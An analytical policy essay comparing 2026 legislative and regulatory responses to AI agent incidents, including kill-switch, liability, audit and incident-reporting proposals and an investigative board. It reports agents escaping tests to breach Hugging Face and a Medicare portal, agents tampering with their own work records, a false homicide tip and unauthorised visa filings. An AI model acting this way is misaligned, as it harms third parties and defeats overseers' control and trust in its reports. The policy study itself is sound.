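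In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had said in August that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he proposed passing it in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could rewrite the exclusion for tests.

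### Making companies answer for their agents

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Graham (2026) reported the proposal on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

The bill responds to a problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which has punished intentional intrusions since 1986. An opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages*, argues that a human who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. The clearest evidence of intent came from the agents, which had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but nobody can prosecute an agent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

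Unlike a shutdown requirement, liability could have affected the decision of June 27, because it gives a company a reason to stop a suspicious test. The strength of that reason depends on the sums involved. If, to use invented figures, staff see a 2% chance of a test breaking into another company and doing $5 million of damage, the expected compensation is $100,000, which may be less than the cost of halting tens of thousands of agents for a week. The Hugging Face breach did little harm to customers, so compensation alone would have been a weak incentive. Criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent, but if they punished engineers for failures that nobody could foresee, companies might give up useful tests.

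Hawley was working on AI liability before the breach. In 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue the manufacturer, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Product liability developed around goods that companies sell, so it fits an unreleased prototype less well than a rule written for hacking by agents would.

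Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would cover how to monitor agents continuously and keep logs that nobody can alter. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their work, so such logs could have made the investigation easier. The logs would have done less to stop the breach, since OpenAI's existing monitoring had raised an alert two weeks earlier.

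### Three larger bills

The other bill of July 23, the FRONTIER Act, also began before the breach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4 that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to take part. On July 23, they introduced the draft's part on advanced AI separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

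The July version would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors explain in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. The bill could therefore cover a company before it sells anything, which makes the bill easier to apply to internal work than the Kill Switch Act.

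Much of the dispute over FRONTIER is about whether it should limit state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. This disagreement has no obvious connection to the breach, but it could determine whether the audits become law.

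By early December, lawmakers had proposed two more bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They call FRONTIER the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Such monitors could have seen the June alert, but requiring approval only at release could not have affected a prototype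 that OpenAI never meant to release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the proposal most closely connected to the breach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Sara Jacobs of California complaining that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". She wrote the bill with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind any of the three current versions. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

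Campaigners had asked for such coverage in September. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and called for independent evaluation before both internal and external use. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July. The letter came three weeks after the detailed reports on the breach, so better information may have changed what the group asked for. However, worries about internal models are older than the breach.

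The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the breach.

All three bills would also lead to more tests of dangerous abilities, and the breach happened during such a test. An evaluator who checks whether a model can break into computers has to let it try, so a law that requires more evaluations without setting containment standards could make another escape more likely. Government evaluators would need to follow those standards too.

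### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Hashim and colleagues note that in December the White House task force gave companies until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The accord can take effect much sooner than a bill that Congress has not passed. An auditor who saw both the June 27 alert and the takeover discovered on July 5 might have connected them, which OpenAI's incident leaders did not do in time. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company that limits what its auditors see or ignores their advice mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the White House.

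### The proposals compared

The table applies the test for misdirected rules to each measure, assuming that it had been in force by May 2026.

| Measure | Likely effect on the breach | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act: shutdown ability and federal orders | Almost none, since OpenAI could already stop the test | Doubtful, and it excludes structured tests |
| Kill Switch Act: reports within 15 days | None as written; if it covered tests, a report on the May events might have helped | Same limits |
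| Hawley–Murphy bill: liability for hacking | Could have given staff a stronger reason to stop in June | Yes, if it covers a developer's own tests |
| Stop Rogue AI Act: standards and secure logs | Would have helped investigators more than it helped prevention | Only if the standards cover testing |
| FRONTIER Act: audits and incident reports | Could have exposed weak containment if auditors examined it | Probably, since coverage follows research spending |
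| MONITOR Act: approval before release | None from the licence itself | The licence applies only at release |
| SAFE AI Act: standards and evaluators on site | Could have improved containment or led someone to act on the alert | Yes, before internal use |
| White House accord: outside auditors | Could have connected the warnings if auditors saw them | Depends on what each company shows them |

The measures most likely to help would let someone outside the test team see the warnings, or impose consequences for ignoring them. The Kill Switch Act would do neither in an internal test. Even the better measures depend on details, such as whether an evaluator can order a company to halt a test that its staff want to continue.

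None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September and has since been planning new rules on AI.

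The long delay makes a duty to notify victims an obvious remedy, though it could have helped only once OpenAI knew. The American proposals would not necessarily create such a duty. Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would report to the Department of Homeland Security, which would not have to tell the Australian government. When an American company's agents have entered a country's systems, that country therefore has good reason to write its own notification rule, even if Congress passes every pending bill.

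## Who establishes the facts of an AI incident, and how quickly

OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that one of its agents had entered the Australian Medicare portal in June. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), it told the government on September 10 in an email to a general inbox. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished its own investigation.

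An accurate account of an AI incident usually has to start with the developer's records, which show what the agents were told to do, what they did, and often the reasoning they wrote down. Victims can study their own computers, as Hugging Face did, but only if they notice something is wrong. Legislators who want a better account than the news provides therefore depend on how soon the developer checks its records and whom it tells.

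### From a false police tip to a public report

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic described several cases in which its Claude models had done things nobody asked for on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

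The dates come from Anthropic's report, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | July 18 | |
| Anthropic finds it in test logs | September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 9 |
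| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | 2 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". But 72 of the 83 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a stricter deadline for telling the police could have saved nine days at most. The police had not noticed the tip either, because the email announcing it went to a spam folder.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another test, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). None had been processed. Anthropic published its report more than four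 months after the May application. If someone had noticed that application in May, Anthropic could have corrected the test before the model filed the other 19.

Anthropic investigated quickly once it started looking. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, it began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. But the earliest incidents dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

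The police tip also shows how a headline and a company's report can suggest different remedies. Novaknown's headline suggests that the model disobeyed, since it had been told to submit nothing destructive. Anthropic's report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, adds that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". People who read only the headline may want a more obedient model, while those who read the report may want clearer instructions. Either could help. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would have prevented the tip under either explanation.

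### When the AI system is the source of the trouble

A week after Anthropic's report, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's controls. Those controls include written and unwritten policies, and an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

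The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody or something endangers a computer system or the information on it. The Hugging Face breach was both. If a criminal directs an AI agent to break into a bank, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. The visa applications seem to be only a control incident, because the model strayed from its practice form without breaking into anything. The police tip is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the instructions implicitly forbade false statements to the police and whether a single message caught by a spam filter was significant.

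These categories could make early news reports less misleading. Early coverage of the Hugging Face breach, for instance, left open whether a criminal was directing the agents. Companies might respond to criminals by checking their customers more carefully or blocking certain requests, but they need better containment and training to deal with agents acting without such direction. If the first announcement included the suspected category and how certain the investigators were, legislators would be less likely to choose the wrong remedies.

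The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. OpenAI's early warnings were more than near misses by this standard, because the agents that reached the internet in May and entered other parts of OpenAI's network in June had already broken their operator's controls.

### What companies have to report

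No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such events. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a company may have no duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in a test if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. On the day of Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force said developers must report incidents immediately, and it later put an official in charge of designing a process. State laws, European law and the federal guidance set out more specific arrangements.

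| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mostly limited to death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police | An annual summary without company names |
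| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial services department | Annual reports from that office |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No automatic publication |
| US federal guidance | A control incident or near miss | None that is binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

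The state laws set firm reporting deadlines but define reportable incidents narrowly. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. From the start of 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, using much the same definition.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office under the European rule, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The rule's scope is disputed, however, and the breach may not have been a "serious incident", because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

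If the state deadlines had applied to the police tip, Anthropic would have met California's 15 days but missed New York's 72 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither would have made Anthropic find the tip sooner, and a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to keep good logs and check them.

With good monitoring, a shorter reporting deadline can matter a great deal. If a 72-hour deadline had covered OpenAI's June 27 alert, a report would have been due by June 30, 11 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen during the intrusion.

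None of these rules guarantees that the public will see a full report soon. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature. Legislators who read them could write a better bill even while newspapers repeat the wrong explanation. There are good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) withholds the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But an agency could usually publish the dates and likely cause of an incident without helping future intruders.

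### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database, a public collection inspired by aviation safety databases, relies on news and other media. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database. They accept that its reliance on the media makes it a poor tool for learning why AI systems fail, but they found it useful for studying what people expect of companies and how companies respond. For instance, they found that having an identifiable culprit did not necessarily lead to more accountability.

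The database averages about five reports per incident, but those reports may not come from independent investigations. A database built from the July stories about Hugging Face, for example, would mostly have repeated OpenAI's account and left out the June alert, so readers could not have used it to check the popular account. Editors can add later reports, but only if someone publishes them.

Such databases also miss incidents nobody notices. In August, no reporter could have written about the police tip, because neither Anthropic nor the police knew it existed. Counts based on news stories are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents misbehave, and a sudden rise may mean only that companies have started looking.

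### Getting candid reports

Reports from developers could fill some of these gaps, but a company has reason to withhold anything a court could use against it. Hoefer points out that the details engineers most need, such as what failed and when staff knew, are just as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. The liability bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would give a company more reason to stop a suspicious test, but also more reason to say little about one that went wrong.

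*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and examines choices such as whether a regulator should receive the reports, whether near misses count, and whether people can report anonymously. The answers depend on what the system is for. Engineers trying to learn from mistakes may get more information if reports are anonymous, but a regulator needs names to punish violations. Hoefer reports that GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending AI reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

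American aviation has separate systems for punishing violations and learning from them. Pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect a company that promptly reports an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, while still holding the company liable if the agent then damages someone else's computers.

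### A board with the power to demand records

Companies currently decide what most outside investigators can see. OpenAI chose the dates covered by the METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. After Anthropic disclosed its July incidents, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the company had not released its logs and had failed to fully answer most of his questions. Google waited nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

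In September, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Like the NTSB, which investigated TWA 800, it would have five members with five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. It could compel testimony, investigate near misses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal fault. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November members of both parties backed another bill to create a review board for cybersecurity and AI.

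A board with the power to obtain records could have asked OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue on June 27, which no independent investigator has examined. It would not have to rely on companies' goodwill or agree with them on what to ask. But Markey's bill focuses on AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal system, so its case would depend on whether it counted as critical infrastructure. The visa applications reached a federal website but were not a hack. A board meant to explain AI incidents should be able to investigate serious control incidents wherever they occur.

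A promise not to assign fault also gives companies less protection than it may seem to, because lawyers can draw their own conclusions from a published report. In aviation, American law addresses this by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can still seek the underlying evidence. The same arrangement would suit AI because it would let investigators state plainly what went wrong without making the company immune from lawsuits.

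The board would also need unusual staff, because explaining why an AI agent acted requires people who can interpret its written reasoning as well as people who can reconstruct how an intruder moved through a network. Established cybersecurity firms are good at the second task, and critics of the METR and Redwood inquiry ask why AI companies don't use them instead, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Investigation methods are still developing. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as areas for future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

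A board that investigates AI incidents needs independence from companies and protection from politicians who might close it when it becomes inconvenient. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and it had no power to compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board created by statute, with fixed terms and its own budget, would be harder to shut down in the middle of an investigation.

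### Whether investigators can finish in time

Legislators can finish a law long before investigators finish their work. After the crash of TWA Flight 800, Congress paid for new bomb detectors nearly four years before the NTSB issued its final report. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to report on a widespread flaw in the Log4j software, and the Kemeny Commission took about as long to report on Three Mile Island.

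Investigators of an AI incident can start at once if the developer has kept its logs, whereas crash investigators may first have to recover evidence from the sea. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face breach came out five weeks after OpenAI's admission. That was too late to influence the July bills as introduced, but early enough for Congress to amend them.

A board could also publish in stages. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month of a serious accident that states the known facts but not the cause. A similar report on Hugging Face, published by August 20, could have disclosed the June alert and the July 7 restart and left open why the agents acted as they did. Legislators would then have had good reason to consider rules for stopping tests, whatever investigators later learned about the scorer.

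Early publication also has risks, as the false alarm about the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island showed. A preliminary report on an AI incident should therefore distinguish records that investigators have checked from the company's explanation of them. It should also list the unanswered questions that could change the choice of safeguard.

### Reopening a rule when the findings arrive

If a law cannot wait, legislators can include a review clause, which requires them or an agency to reconsider a rule at a set time or after a set event. In the invented ferry fleet, the mistaken battery rule leaves nine fires a year, while the fuel rule would leave six. Keeping the battery rule for ten years would result in 90 fires. If investigators reported after two years and the fuel rule then replaced the battery rule, there would be 18 fires in the first two years and 48 in the next eight, or 66 in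 all. The review would prevent 24 of the 30 extra fires that the mistake would otherwise cause.

This works only if the review leads to a decision. The FAA answered the NTSB's fuel tank recommendations within about two months, but it did not set limits for existing aircraft until 2008. A stronger clause would give an agency perhaps 90 days after an investigation's findings to explain publicly which causes each safeguard addresses. The agency would then have to propose any necessary changes by a fixed date, and a court could enforce both deadlines.

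The clause must also cover the part of the law that might be wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could not use its yearly updates to remove the exclusion for structured tests, even if the August reports persuaded it that the exclusion was a mistake. The American vaccine injury law was more flexible because its table of injuries could be adjusted. An agency with the power to change the law in this way should have to publish its reasons and answer the investigators' findings, so that it cannot ignore the evidence.

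Some laws instead expire unless legislators renew them. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, well after the 9/11 Commission had reported. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to consider new evidence, but it does not require them to check the rule against that evidence. A useful safeguard can also lapse because an investigation ran late or Congress was deadlocked. For AI rules, it would usually be safer to keep the safeguard in force while the agency decides whether to replace it.
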